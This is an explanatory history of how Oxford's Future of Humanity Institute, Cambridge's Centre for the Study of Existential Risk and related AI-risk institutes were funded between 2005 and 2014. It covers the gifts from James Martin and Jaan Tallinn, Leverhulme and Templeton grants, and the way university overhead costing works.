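# Who paid for the first institutes on AI and humanity's future: technology founders, the Leverhulme Trust and Templeton money, 2005 to 2026

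## What the institutes were and how a university research centre is paid for

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a research institute at Cambridge University. It studies existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, and focuses on those from new technologies such as advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, who had made his money as a co-founder of the internet telephone company Skype. CSER's launch in November 2012 drew press coverage around the world, but it had no premises or long-term funding. Seventeen months later it was still looking for enough money to begin research.

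A centre can have a name and an audience before it has a budget, which looks odd from outside. It helps to know what kinds of money a British university takes in, what conditions each kind carries, and how little research an ordinary private donation pays for.

### The institutes

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford ran from 2005 to 2024 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom and was the model for much that followed. Beckstead (2014), in *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, put its budget at about £700,000 a year, which paid twelve staff, nine of them researchers. Ó hÉigeartaigh managed FHI and was then moving most of his time to CSER. Beckstead also worked for FHI, and warned his readers that he might have asked it easy questions. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) grew out of CSER and opened in 2016 on a ten-year grant of £10 million.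 It studies the opportunities and problems that AI brings. Cambridge leads it, with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley as partners.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) are American non-profits outside any university. MIRI, which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013, worked on the technical problem of making advanced AI safe. FLI, which Tallinn co-founded in 2014, raises money and funds other people's research. Organisations like these set their own pay and overheads, while CSER, FHI and CFI had to follow their universities' rules on hiring, accounting and reporting. Those rules make a large difference to what a donation can pay for.

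### The funders

Tallinn is the clearest example of one type of funder, a living person with a technology fortune. Such a donor can decide alone and quickly, and Tallinn had also helped to found the centre he was funding.

The Leverhulme Trust, by contrast, gets its income from an endowment. William Lever, the soap manufacturer who became the first Viscount Leverhulme, died in 1925 and left part of his shares in Lever Brothers, later part of Unilever, on trust. The income was to go to certain trade charities and to scholarships for research and education. In 1983 the High Court approved splitting the trust between these two purposes, and the Leverhulme Trust has since funded only research and education. Its *Trustees’ Annual Report and Financial Statements 2024* (2024) puts its funds at £4,006 million at the end of that year, with Unilever shares still making up nearly half of its investments.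 The Trust received 3,858 applications in 2024 and made 661 grants, worth £120.3 million. The Charity Commission's register entry, *The Leverhulme Trust*, gives its income that year as £103.7 million, all from investments.

Applicants to the Leverhulme Trust choose what they want to study, without direction from the trustees or a living donor. They can propose work in any field except medicine, which the Trust thinks other funders already support well. Its largest single awards go to research centres, which can receive up to £10 million over ten years.

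The investor Sir John Templeton (1912–2008) endowed several foundations. The most relevant here is the Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF), which dates from 1996 and pays for research on "what it means to be human" (Templeton World Charity Foundation, *About Us*). A directory of aid organisations gives the Bahamas as its legal residence (DevelopmentAid, *Templeton World Charity Foundation*), and its announcement of a new president came from Nassau (Templeton World Charity Foundation, 2024). Templeton lived there for the last four decades of his life.

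### Gifts and grants

University accountants treat a gift and a grant as different things, and the difference settles how much a funder can formally ask for. Under the definitions in the University of Oxford's *Donations*, a gift is a voluntary transfer of money that the university afterwards owns in full, and the donor "may not retain any explicit or implicit control" over it. A grant pays for specific research, and the recipient works within constraints that the sponsor lays down. (A contract goes further still, and obliges the university to deliver a defined result.)

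Finance staff at the University of Cambridge use an example to help departments tell research grants from donations. Money to examine how shark migration relates to global warming is probably a research grant, while money for the research and other activities of a "Professor Plum" is probably a donation. A grant usually starts with an application or a detailed proposal, often judged by reviewers in a competition. It tends to come with terms on publication and intellectual property, a list of what the money may buy, and a duty to report. Reporting alone is weak evidence of a grant, because Cambridge also lets departments send regular reports to a donor and still count the money as a donation.

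The Leverhulme Trust fits the grant pattern closely. Its decisions draw on peer reviewers' comments, and in most of its schemes between 15 and 35 per cent of applicants succeed. Holders of multi-year awards report every year and again at the end, and the Trust grades the reports. A private donor may do none of this. The donor chooses whom to fund, perhaps after a few conversations, and the paperwork can be a letter.

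On paper, a donor cannot pick the staff. In its donor charter, the University of Oxford reserves the right to nominate candidates and to run the search and selection itself, on grounds of academic freedom. Such rules limit formal control, but a donor can still voice hopes, and a centre that wants a second gift may listen to them. A condition written into an award, an expectation voiced by a donor and an influence inferred by critics are worth distinguishing because each needs its own kind of evidence.

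A donor can still attach a purpose to a gift. A centre may spend restricted money only on a named purpose, and unrestricted money as it judges best. Oxford's accountants define the terms slightly differently. They treat a gift as restricted if the donor has specified in writing a purpose narrower than general teaching and research, or has given it in writing to a sub-unit of a department. A gift to an institute inside a faculty can therefore count as restricted for the university but seem entirely unrestricted to the institute's director. Oxford treats gifts under £10,000, and gifts the department can spend within the financial year, as unrestricted even if they meet either test.

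FHI's position in 2014 shows how much this matters in practice. More than four fifths of its money came from industry and academic funders, through two large projects, one ending in August 2015 and the other in April 2016. It also had about £100,000 in reserves and general funds, which Ó hÉigeartaigh described as extremely valuable to the institute. FHI had recently used its reserves to keep two researchers who were between grants, and such gaps came up often. He also told Beckstead that Bostrom and one colleague, Daniel Dewey, could work almost entirely on what they thought most important, while the others had fairly substantial constraints from institutional funders. Private money paid for Dewey's post, but Bostrom's salary came from one of the large projects, so project money did not always restrict a researcher. Ó hÉigeartaigh was also explaining how he would use new donations, which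 gave him some reason to stress the limits of the existing funding.

The accounts also do not always separate gifts from research grants, so a grant recorded at Cambridge may be a donation from one person. According to the University of Cambridge's *Donations for Research*, a department may accept a donation of more than £50,000 for a specific research project as a gift and then record it as a research grant. This benefits the university because the income then counts in the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of university research. The donor gets no rights in any inventions, and the researchers face lighter budget controls than on an ordinary grant.

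### Full economic cost

The full economic cost of a university research project includes salaries and the project's share of buildings, central services and senior staff time. Research Councils UK, which represented the public research funders, asked universities to state the full cost in their proposals, and the councils paid 80 per cent of most of it. Cambridge has had to cost its grants on this basis since September 2005.

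The University of Cambridge's *Briefing note* includes a worked example with figures from June 2019. In it, one researcher works full time on a project for three years, and a senior academic spends a tenth of their time on it.

- Salary, travel and other direct costs come to £196,000.
- The senior academic's time adds £35,000.
- Cambridge then charges £7,251 for buildings and £58,495 for indirect costs (personnel, finance, libraries, computing) for each full-time year of office-based research. The researcher and the academic together make 3.3 such years, which adds £23,928 and £193,034.

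The total is £447,962, more than twice the direct cost. A research council would pay £358,370 of it. Charities (Cambridge gives Leverhulme as an example) pay the direct costs in full plus whatever overhead their terms allow. A charity whose terms allowed no overhead would pay £196,000, or about 44 per cent of the total.

National figures point the same way. In the Office for Students' *Annual TRAC 2024-25* (2026), a survey of university costs, institutions in England and Northern Ireland recovered 55.8 per cent of the full economic cost of research for UK charities, against 69.8 per cent for the research councils. The state makes up part of the gap through a charity support fund. Cambridge's share for 2026–27 is £26.1 million, according to Research England's *2026 to 2027 grant data tables*, and the Research England figure for Oxford is £37.3 million. (TWCF, as an overseas charity, falls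 outside the "UK charities" line. The survey puts such funders in with industry, at 76.5 per cent for the whole mixed group, which says very little about any one of them.)

When a charity is praised for funding a centre, the host university and the taxpayer are usually paying for some of it too. The same goes for private gifts. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that FHI had to apply full economic costing to posts on research council money but could usually waive it for posts that philanthropists paid for. A waiver lowers the price to the donor, but the university must then pay for overheads such as heating from other funds.

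Oxford still charged £8,000 per researcher per year for infrastructure, plus office rent. The university's later guidelines, *Use of Trust Income to Cover the Infrastructure Charge* (2019), allow a trust fund for an academic post to pay this charge only if the fund's terms do not forbid it, and only after the fund has covered the salary and other direct costs. For general departmental funds, the guidelines say that managers may prefer to spend the money on more "donor friendly" purposes where the donor expects reports, presumably because few donors want to read that they paid for overheads.

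### What a researcher-year cost

In 2014, one researcher cost FHI about £55,000 a year, covering salary, national insurance, pension, office rent and bare essentials. The figure rose to about £77,000 with travel, conferences, workshops and a share of staff time for supervision, administration and publicity. The table shows how many researcher-years three sums would buy at those rates. The last column uses Cambridge's 2019 example, which works out at about £149,000 a year. That example comes from another university and a later year, so it gives only a rough idea of what the waiver was worth.

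| Sum | At £55,000 (bare essentials) | At £77,000 (with support) | At about £149,000 (full economic cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60,000 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| £1.5 million | 27 | 19 | 10 |
| £10 million | 182 | 130 | 67 |

Tallinn started CSER with a gift of £60,000, which would have kept one researcher for about thirteen months on bare terms, or nine with proper support. At the higher rate, £1.5 million pays for six researchers for three years, with a little left over, and £10 million pays for thirteen over ten years at 2014 prices. Because a charity like Leverhulme does not pay full economic cost, what a grant of that size buys is closer to the bare-terms figure than to the fully supported one, and the host universities cover the rest.

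These are researcher-years, but a centre also needs other staff. With £1.5–2 million, CSER planned in April 2014 to hire a full-time director, four postdocs (researchers with doctorates, on fixed-term contracts) and a half-time administrator for three years. That is 16.5 years of work, at roughly £90,000 to £120,000 a year. A professor costs an employer much more than a junior researcher, which probably explains much of the difference. With about £5 million, CSER would have hired eight or nine postdocs, a director, a project manager and an administrator, though Ó hÉigeartaigh expected some trouble finding good people for the last four or five research posts.

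Given these sums, £60,000 could not pay for a research programme. It was seed funding, a small first sum for setting up a centre and raising more money. It could also help attract matching funds, which one source gives, or an applicant must find, in proportion to money from another. The Leverhulme Trust's early career fellowships, for instance, have paid half of a young academic's salary for three years while the host university paid the other half. In 2014, CSER had been promised £50,000 a year, probably for three years, and needed another £20,000 a year to fund a postdoc. A foundation that typically paid half the cost of a project had also expressed interest. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the most direct route to a full launch might be for CSER to cover the other half of the first year's cost from seed money and donations.

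Seed money also paid for the time it took to write grant applications. CSER was preparing an application for £1.5 million, which it planned to send to a major foundation in late May 2014. It expected a decision in November, two years after its launch.

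## 2005 to 2012: James Martin's gift to Oxford and the first cheques from technology founders

FHI opened seven years before CSER, with money from James Martin, who had studied physics at Oxford in the 1950s and grown rich from books and consultancy about computers. He wrote more than 100 textbooks, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin*, and in *The Wired Society* (1978) he predicted fairly accurately how computers and telecommunications would change daily life. He later wrote about the future of humanity and lived on a private island in Bermuda.

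### Martin's gift

In June 2005 Martin gave Oxford £60 million ($100 million) for an interdisciplinary research school, as Physics Today's *Oxford tackles the future* (2005) reported. It was the largest gift in the university's history. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a chapter of a book about people who work on catastrophic risks, puts it at more than £70 million. Exchange rates probably explain some of the gap, since in 2009, after the pound had fallen, the news site edie converted the same $100 million to £71 million.

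Oxford named the new body the James Martin 21st Century School (now the Oxford Martin School). It funded institutes across the university and at first had no central building. CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, reported in *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems* that the funding was £3 million a year, indefinitely. That is 5 per cent of £60 million, a plausible income from an endowment.

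Martin thought university researchers had become too specialised, and he wanted to give scholars the time and resources to think imaginatively about the future. The School's purpose was very broad, and Physics Today gave global warming and shorter working hours as examples of what it might study.

Bostrom, then a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's philosophy faculty, had to argue for a share of Martin's gift. Ough reports that Bostrom heard about Martin's plans through another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, and made his case to the university's development office, which handles fundraising. FHI staff also tell of a dinner where Bostrom talked about existential risk and left Martin "blown away". Ough heard this second-hand, because Martin died in 2013 and Bostrom could no longer remember which dinner happened when.

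A small part of the gift went to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), enough to fund a few people for three years. The School could count on its income indefinitely, but FHI had to ask for extensions. FHI said on an early web page that it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects".

Neither Ough nor *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), a history by one of FHI's first researchers, mentions any condition from Martin on what FHI should study. Sandberg recalls that Martin took a special interest in FHI's research and spoke up for it on his visits to Oxford. The School expected FHI to look for long-term, overarching issues while its other institutes took more specific topics, and the School's director, Ian Goldin, pressed researchers to show how their work could change policy. Sandberg remembers all this as a help, since the School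 was willing to support policy work around the world.

### The matched giving of 2009

In March 2009 Martin offered the School another $50 million if other donors matched it. Each matching donation had to fund research at the School, be at least $1 million and arrive before 12 March 2010. Martin made the offer during a financial crisis, and later said that people had thought he was "nuts".

The School met the target. Newman (2010), in *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it*, counted 30 donors, among them the financiers George Soros and Adrian Beecroft. The Oxford Martin School announced that the donors included individuals, charities, companies and research bodies. With Martin's share, the scheme raised $100 million.

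The James Martin 21st Century School's *Special edition summer newsletter 2010* (2010) reports that academics and donors submitted more than 35 applications for matched funding, and that the School selected the 19 projects that best met its criteria. A project therefore needed both a donor of its own and the School's approval to get some of Martin's second gift.

The newsletter lists FHI as an existing institute with no newly matched project, while the institutes for stem cells, migration and ageing each had one. The matching scheme's minimum donation was probably too high for FHI's supporters. It was nearly as much as FHI's private donors gave in all the years before 2016, which was £760,000, or about $1.2 million at the exchange rate Newman used.

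### What FHI received

Sandberg gives these sums for FHI's main funding up to 2016:

| Source | Period | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Martin School, Future of Technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| A private donor, alongside that programme | 2012–2014 | £225,000 |
| Amlin, an insurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
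| Private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 |

He puts the Martin School's share at 60 per cent, with Amlin and private donors at 20 per cent each. The £760,000 may include the £225,000, but the shares are roughly the same either way. These figures leave out the research grants that staff won, so they overstate how much of FHI's work the School paid for.

The first £1.3 million averages about £190,000 a year, or 6 per cent of the School's £3 million. In its early years, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. To do more, it had to find other money. Its first major project was ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008. Sandberg writes that he and his colleagues tried to produce what the EU had paid for while protecting some time for the questions they cared about most.

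Even so, FHI staff sometimes took on less relevant topics to bring in money, and felt they had to write papers other academics would recognise. Hiring came under similar pressure because faculty from outside FHI sat on the appointment panels. FHI still produced 40 journal papers and five books between November 2005 and July 2007, though Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of its early research may have served the grants more than FHI's own aims.

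Some outsiders noticed the lack of focus. In an online discussion that Sandberg quotes, Bostrom replied that without enough private money "we have to chase academic funding pots", and that it would be unfortunate if donors held the results against FHI. He was appealing for donations, but Sandberg's account of those years matches his explanation.

In 2011 FHI secured a second round of Martin School money, whose written purpose was to study long-range technological change and the possible social effects of future technologies. This was broad enough to cover subjects far from human extinction. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne used the programme to produce their widely cited estimate that computers could take over 47 per cent of jobs.

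The Oxford Martin School's own pages give different dates for the end of its support. *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012 as the end of direct funding, while *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives 2015. Both could be right if the first grant ended in 2012 and the technology programme ended in 2015.

### Tallinn, Thiel and the Singularity Institute

Martin gave to a university for a broad purpose, whereas Tallinn had one specific worry and wrote his first cheque to an organisation independent of any university.

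Jaan Tallinn, a programmer with a background in physics, had sold his Skype shares after eBay bought the company in 2005. In 2007, while looking for something to do next, he came across an online essay called "Staring into the Singularity". In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that human civilisation would end within thirty years with the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people across a broad range of areas. Yudkowsky was a self-taught theorist and a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI.

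According to *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a profile of Tallinn in Popular Science's Winter 2018 issue, he then wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's more than 1,000 articles and blog posts, put them in chronological order and format them for his iPhone. He spent most of a year reading them. They convinced him that superintelligent AI might wipe people out, or dominate them as people dominate apes. He emailed Yudkowsky to say that preparing for such AI was "one of the top tasks for humanity".

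Tallinn and Yudkowsky met in about 2009 at a Panera Bread café in Millbrae, California, and talked for four hours. Yudkowsky recalled that Tallinn really understood the ideas and the details, which he found very rare. Afterwards Tallinn wrote the Singularity Institute a cheque for $5,000.

By 2018 Tallinn had given MIRI more than $600,000 and FHI, which he called "the most interesting place in the universe", more than $310,000. He was then supporting 11 organisations with different approaches to AI safety, hoping that one would work. He has said that he gives promising new groups some seed money, then increases it if they last and become productive. The first $5,000 fits that description. Popular Science mentions no application or outside review for it, only the year of reading and then a long conversation.

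Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, also funded MIRI through his foundation. It had given $1.6 million by 2018, more than twice as much as Tallinn had. Popular Science reports only the total, which gives little indication of what Thiel expected in return.

None of these sums would have kept an institute open for long. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), a short survey by the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1.1 million each. At that rate, Thiel's total would have covered about a year and a half of MIRI's spending, and Tallinn's a little over six months. Tallinn's gifts to FHI were less than a tenth of what the Martin School had paid.

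MIRI also raised money from much smaller donors, and had its own version of Martin's matching scheme, which had required a gift of $1 million to Oxford to qualify for a match. One supporter explained in the comments on *MIRI's Winter 2013 Matching Challenge* that his $5,000 would bring MIRI $20,000, because larger donors were matching new gifts of that size three to one. MIRI reached its target three weeks early.

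### Amlin and the insurance project

FHI had no such group of supporters to call on when one of its grants ended and it failed to win a follow-on grant (a further award to continue the work). It turned to Amlin, a company in the insurance and reinsurance business. (Reinsurers sell insurance to insurers, which spreads the cost of very large disasters.)

Insurers relied on the same few complicated models to estimate losses from catastrophes. If one of those models was wrong, many companies could underestimate the same danger and run into trouble together. Amlin wanted to know whether this could create a systemic risk, a threat to the whole industry comparable to the one behind the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Amlin and FHI studied the models, the biases of the people using them and how beliefs spread in the insurance business. In 2015 they produced a scoring system for systemic risk.

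Sandberg believes this was the first industry collaboration by Oxford's philosophy department. He considers the research useful but "not a natural fit" for FHI, which later handed it to a collaboration with another Oxford institute.

In December 2013, a commenter in an online discussion called *Donating to MIRI vs FHI vs CEA vs CFAR* more or less suggested that FHI was working for whoever would pay, remarking that it needed an insurance company "to stay afloat". Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that FHI had depended heavily on the Amlin deal to keep key researchers and core staff, but that he had other reasons for wanting it. He said Amlin's money would not otherwise have gone to research on existential risk, so FHI was taking nothing from organisations like MIRI. He preferred money from "companies that sponsor rugby teams when they're not sponsoring FHI". He also expected good work on a more conventional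 risk to make FHI's speculative research more credible and bring it to influential new readers.

The project took up some researchers' time, but Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it still increased the total amount of existential risk research at FHI, partly because it paid for people whom academic grants rarely covered. FHI used industry money to hire a project manager and an office administrator who also worked as Bostrom's assistant. The year before, Ó hÉigeartaigh had been manager, fundraiser, press officer, event organiser and researcher all at once. Money with conditions attached paid for much of FHI's growth from four or five staff when he arrived in 2011 to 13 at the end of 2013.

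### How free FHI's researchers were in 2014

Two large projects supplied most of FHI's £700,000 budget in April 2014. They were almost certainly the Martin School's technology programme and the Amlin collaboration, the two programmes that Ó hÉigeartaigh managed besides FHI's core research. The projects were due to end in August 2015 and April 2016, after which FHI had no guaranteed grant income.

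The rest of the 2014 budget came from small private donations and a large one from the technology investor Alexander Tamas, who was funding a fellowship for the AI safety researcher Daniel Dewey until the summer of 2015. FHI had also just won a Leverhulme grant on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with how many people should exist and how well off they should be. The grant would pay for the philosopher Toby Ord, part of Hilary Greaves's time and a new researcher.

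Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that only Bostrom and Dewey were almost free of constraints from funders, though the others could still largely work on what they thought most important. Carl Shulman, a research associate at FHI, had told Open Philanthropy in September 2013 that academic grants came in reliably enough to keep FHI going but often moved its work towards the funders' interests. He also said that applying for them repeatedly took a lot of time.

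Dewey's case is the best evidence that a private gift gives a researcher more freedom. In the 2013 discussion, Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned a researcher funded by a donation, evidently Dewey, who did not have to spend time presenting his results to suit an academic funder. But Tamas's money was for AI safety, which was Dewey's subject anyway. A donor with other interests might have left him less free than a broad research grant would have.

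Bostrom had about as much freedom on project money. Being the director must have helped. If his salary came from the Martin School programme, as the end date suggests, its purpose was also broad enough for almost anything he wanted to write. The programme covered the social effects of future technologies, which easily included *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on the risks of advanced AI. Its money had probably also begun as a private gift from Martin, before the School passed it on as a grant. A researcher's freedom at FHI seems to have depended more on how narrowly the funder had defined the work than on whether the money was a gift or a grant.

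Two people drew this conclusion, and nearly all the testimony comes from FHI. Beckstead was on its staff in 2014 and by 2017 was investigating a possible grant to FHI on behalf of Open Philanthropy (2017). Shulman, Sandberg and Bostrom were also at FHI, and the institute wanted donations. However, in the 2013 discussion Ó hÉigeartaigh told potential donors that he would be very reluctant to see too much money go to FHI at the expense of groups with fewer places to apply for funding. He also said that academic grants usually paid for something reasonably close to what FHI wanted to do.

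His plans for new donations show more specifically where the grants fell short. FHI might have used about £60,000 to run thesis prizes, invite journalists to Oxford or add to its reserves. It could have used £600,000 to hire more core staff, move some researchers off restrictive grants and replace the funding for Bostrom's salary. About eighteen months earlier, FHI had advertised a post and found four highly qualified applicants, but could pay only one of them.

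Bostrom and Dewey, the two researchers with the most freedom, had funding only until the summer of 2015, and FHI's reserves of about £100,000 could not have paid both for a year. Open Philanthropy argued in 2017 that a little over a year of unrestricted reserves would let FHI make job offers without waiting for a grant decision.

FHI could not rely on private donors for all of this, and Ó hÉigeartaigh did not want it to. He valued the 20 per cent from donors so highly because it paid for the outreach, visitors and fundraising that made the other 80 per cent more useful. He thought institutes inside universities should first seek the large academic grants that groups like MIRI could not get. CSER, which he was also helping to set up, was therefore applying to the research councils first.

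## 2012 to 2014: Jaan Tallinn's seed gift and the launch of CSER

CSER grew out of a taxi ride in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011. Huw Price, who was soon to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, was in the city for a conference. He happened to share a cab with Tallinn and asked him what he was working on. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the New York Times, Price (2013) recalled that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. In the University of Cambridge's account, Price said that Tallinn felt this in his pessimistic moments. Price knew the argument that AI might be dangerous, but had never met anyone who found it so pressing, least of all someone who had built successful software.

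Price already knew Martin Rees, who had a similar worry. Rees was Master of Trinity College, Cambridge, and a former president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. He had published a book on catastrophic risks, *Our Final Century*, in 2003, and he worried most about biotechnology. As a doctoral student in Cambridge more than thirty years earlier, Price had enjoyed listening to Rees, according to *A Fair Go*, a University of Cambridge profile marking Price's retirement. Price now thought he could be "a kind of catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn and the people around them.

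Price and Rees arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge, and the three agreed to found CSER when they met there, according to *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015). This was probably the lecture of 1 February 2012 that *The Intelligence Stairway* (Loveless, 2012) reported for the university's Centre for Science and Policy. Tallinn spoke entirely about AI. He described a staircase on which each force that controls the Earth's future creates its successor. Evolution had produced humans, he said, and humans might soon produce machines with general intelligence. He thought this would most likely happen by accident, through a bug in a program, and wanted a policy to prevent it.

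The founders put up a website in June 2012, calling themselves the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk. They planned to write a prospectus for a research centre over the coming months and welcomed "enquiries and offers of support". The Lifeboat Foundation, which Tallinn had advised and given money to since 2007, reprinted their opening statement when it gave him an award in 2012.

### The announcement of November 2012

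On 25 November 2012 the university announced that a philosopher, a scientist and a software engineer were proposing a new centre. In an Associated Press report, *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, Hui (2012) also called it "proposed" and gave 2013 as its launch year. Price hoped that CSER would bring together first-rate researchers from many disciplines to study technological risks in the near and distant future. The university said that prominent people in science, policy, law, risk and computing were signing up as advisers, but did not mention a budget, a building or any staff.

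Price used much of the announcement to argue that such a centre belonged in a university. He accepted that the subject could sound like science fiction, and argued that this made the problem worse. If some of the risks were real but serious researchers avoided them for fear of looking foolish, nobody would find out how large they were. He said Cambridge could give the subject "prominence and academic respectability". He told Hui that people tended to see it as "a flakey concern", and that he and his colleagues wanted to move it into the respectable scientific community.

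The press coverage shows the difficulty he faced. BBC News' *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* carried a picture of the robot from the *Terminator* films and ended with the line "Survival of the human race permitting, the centre will launch next year."

The founders responded by recruiting famous advisers, who by the summer of 2013 included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers. Price later told Hebden that they had deliberately chosen very well-respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness". The advisers made CSER look established, but it still needed funding. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Hebden that people wrongly assumed a university "just gives you money" for a centre with famous names attached.

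### What the seed gift paid for

After the announcement, Price approached FHI about applying for grants together, and Ó hÉigeartaigh began to manage CSER alongside his job in Oxford. By the summer of 2013, Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) was hosting CSER and providing logistical support.

Tallinn's seed gift paid for most of CSER's early work. Part of it paid FHI, in Oxford, for a share of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, so that FHI could hire part-time staff to take over some of his work. The rest went on grant applications and fundraising, travel by the founders, workshops and lectures, help with the website and a little administration in Cambridge. In early 2014 Rees was organising two workshops on emerging technologies for senior scientists and policymakers. In February the three founders gave what the South China Morning Post described as CSER's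 first public lecture.

The gift did not pay for any research posts, and all three founders had other demanding commitments. In the discussion below Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Update on establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, a reader complained that the organisers of such projects seemed unwilling to give their own money or time.

Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that they were giving both. Price and Rees had been meeting funders, writing applications, finding advisers and dealing with the university. Tallinn had given the seed money and was making introductions, speaking to the press and helping to design the website. Ó hÉigeartaigh planned to end Tallinn's web design work, which he thought a poor use of someone with his earning power and influence. He preferred to do the routine work himself so that the founders could make contacts that he could not.

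This was fairly cheap. Until spring 2014, Ó hÉigeartaigh spent about 30 per cent of his time on CSER. At FHI's rates for a researcher, that would have cost between £16,500 and £23,000 a year, though a manager's salary may have been different. Some of the seed money was still unspent in April 2014, well over a year after the announcement.

Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned no written condition on the gift in his update or in what he told Beckstead in 2014. Both times he described its purpose as getting the centre started, which left the founders to decide almost everything else. Tallinn was one of the founders, so he hardly needed a written condition to influence those decisions. CSER's website profile, *Jaan Tallinn*, also lists him as a member of the advisory board.

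### £60,000 or $200,000

Sources differ on how much Tallinn gave. Beckstead's notes from April 2014 put the seed funding at £60,000, which he treated as about $100,000. In 2018 Popular Science reported that Tallinn had co-founded CSER in 2012 "with an initial outlay of close to $200,000", roughly twice Beckstead's figure.

Exchange rates cannot explain the difference between the two figures, because a pound would have had to be worth more than three dollars, about double the rate Beckstead used. The figures more likely count different things. Tallinn may have promised a larger sum and paid it in instalments, with only £60,000 received by April 2014. He may also have paid some of CSER's costs himself, or counted later gifts along with the first when he spoke to the magazine six years afterwards.

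In the spring of 2014 CSER had just secured a commitment of £50,000 a year from a donor whom Beckstead does not name. If that donor was Tallinn, the seed gift and the first annual payment would total £110,000, or about $183,000, which is close to the figure given for the "initial outlay" in 2012. But there is no other sign that the money came from him, and it would be odd to count a payment promised in 2014 as part of that outlay.

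The lower figure is safer for the seed gift itself because the man managing the money reported it while he was still spending the gift. The $200,000 may be a fair total for Tallinn's early support, but Popular Science does not break it down or give a source. The University of Cambridge's fundraising page, *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, thanks Tallinn for "a generous donation" but leaves out the amount.

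### Two failed bids for public money

CSER first sought research funding for a programme much more ambitious than Tallinn's gift could have covered. In January 2013 Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta asked the European Research Council (ERC) to fund a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". The application passed the first two rounds. That summer Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that if the application succeeded, CSER could expect to hire a full research team the following spring.

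CSER's ERC bid failed in the last round. In the autumn of 2013, CSER also applied to the Arts and Humanities Research Council, the British public funder for the humanities, and was turned down. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, reviewers had ranked both applications highly. He thought the ERC bid had always been "a long shot" because CSER was asking for a lot of money for something that was not a traditional academic discipline.

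That is plausible, but CSER may have entered a very hard competition. When the European Commission (2013) announced the winners of the ERC's Synergy Grants on 18 December, it described each project as the work of two to four researchers, often from several disciplines, with an average award of €11.5 million. CSER's bid had four lead researchers and was due for a decision at the end of the year, so it was probably in this round, although Ó hÉigeartaigh does not name the scheme. If so, it was one of 450 proposals, of which 13, or about 3 per cent, were successful, according to Agence Europe's *ERC continues pilot initiative on synergies* (2013). Hundreds of proposals in traditional subjects must have failed as well.

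The Synergy scheme was also meant for risky projects that crossed disciplines, which makes it harder to blame the refusal on the unusual mix of subjects. Ó hÉigeartaigh later came close to doing so when he told the journalist Richard Sergay that many people liked the idea of interdisciplinary research but that it had not yet become part of the traditional research environment. The interview was for the Templeton World Charity Foundation's own series, and the foundation was by then paying for much of CSER's work, so he had good reason to stress how much the foundation had done that others would not.

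The ERC did fund work on the subject in August 2015, when it gave Bostrom €2 million to study how to make decisions about speculative but potentially catastrophic threats (Oxford Martin School, *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats*, 2015). His project was much smaller, and he was an established professor at an institute that was already ten years old. In 2013 CSER had asked for enough to build a research centre almost from nothing. The size of that request and CSER's lack of a track record may have counted against CSER at least as much as the topic did.

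Ó hÉigeartaigh did not consider the work wasted, because he expected to reuse the material in applications to private foundations, several of which he thought might be interested. CSER had sought public funding first, but after this change of approach it was relying on foundations and individual donors by early 2014.

### The budget in April 2014

Two of those donors were Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz. Wage worked in finance and came from the effective altruism community, which already supported MIRI and FHI. Its members try to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. He belonged to 80,000 Hours and had helped set up The Life You Can Save, both organisations connected with the movement. Elenowitz came through the university, having worked with Cambridge's fundraising office before. She ran Golden Seeds, a New York fund that invests in young companies.

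In the notice introducing them as sponsors, CSER said they were building on Tallinn's seed funding. Their money was for the coming year's workshops, lectures, grant-writing, fundraising, research networks and media work. CSER did not publish the amount. It may have been the extra £24,000 that Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned to Beckstead in April 2014, since the dates and purposes fit, but neither of them links that sum to these sponsors.

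The £24,000 let Ó hÉigeartaigh move to Cambridge and increase his time on CSER from 30 to 80 per cent. At FHI's basic rate of £55,000 a year, the extra half-post would have cost £27,500 a year, so the money would have lasted about ten and a half months.

CSER's known funding at that point was:

| Source | Sum | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn's seed gift | £60,000, partly spent | Setting up the centre |
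| Further funding | £24,000 | More of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time |
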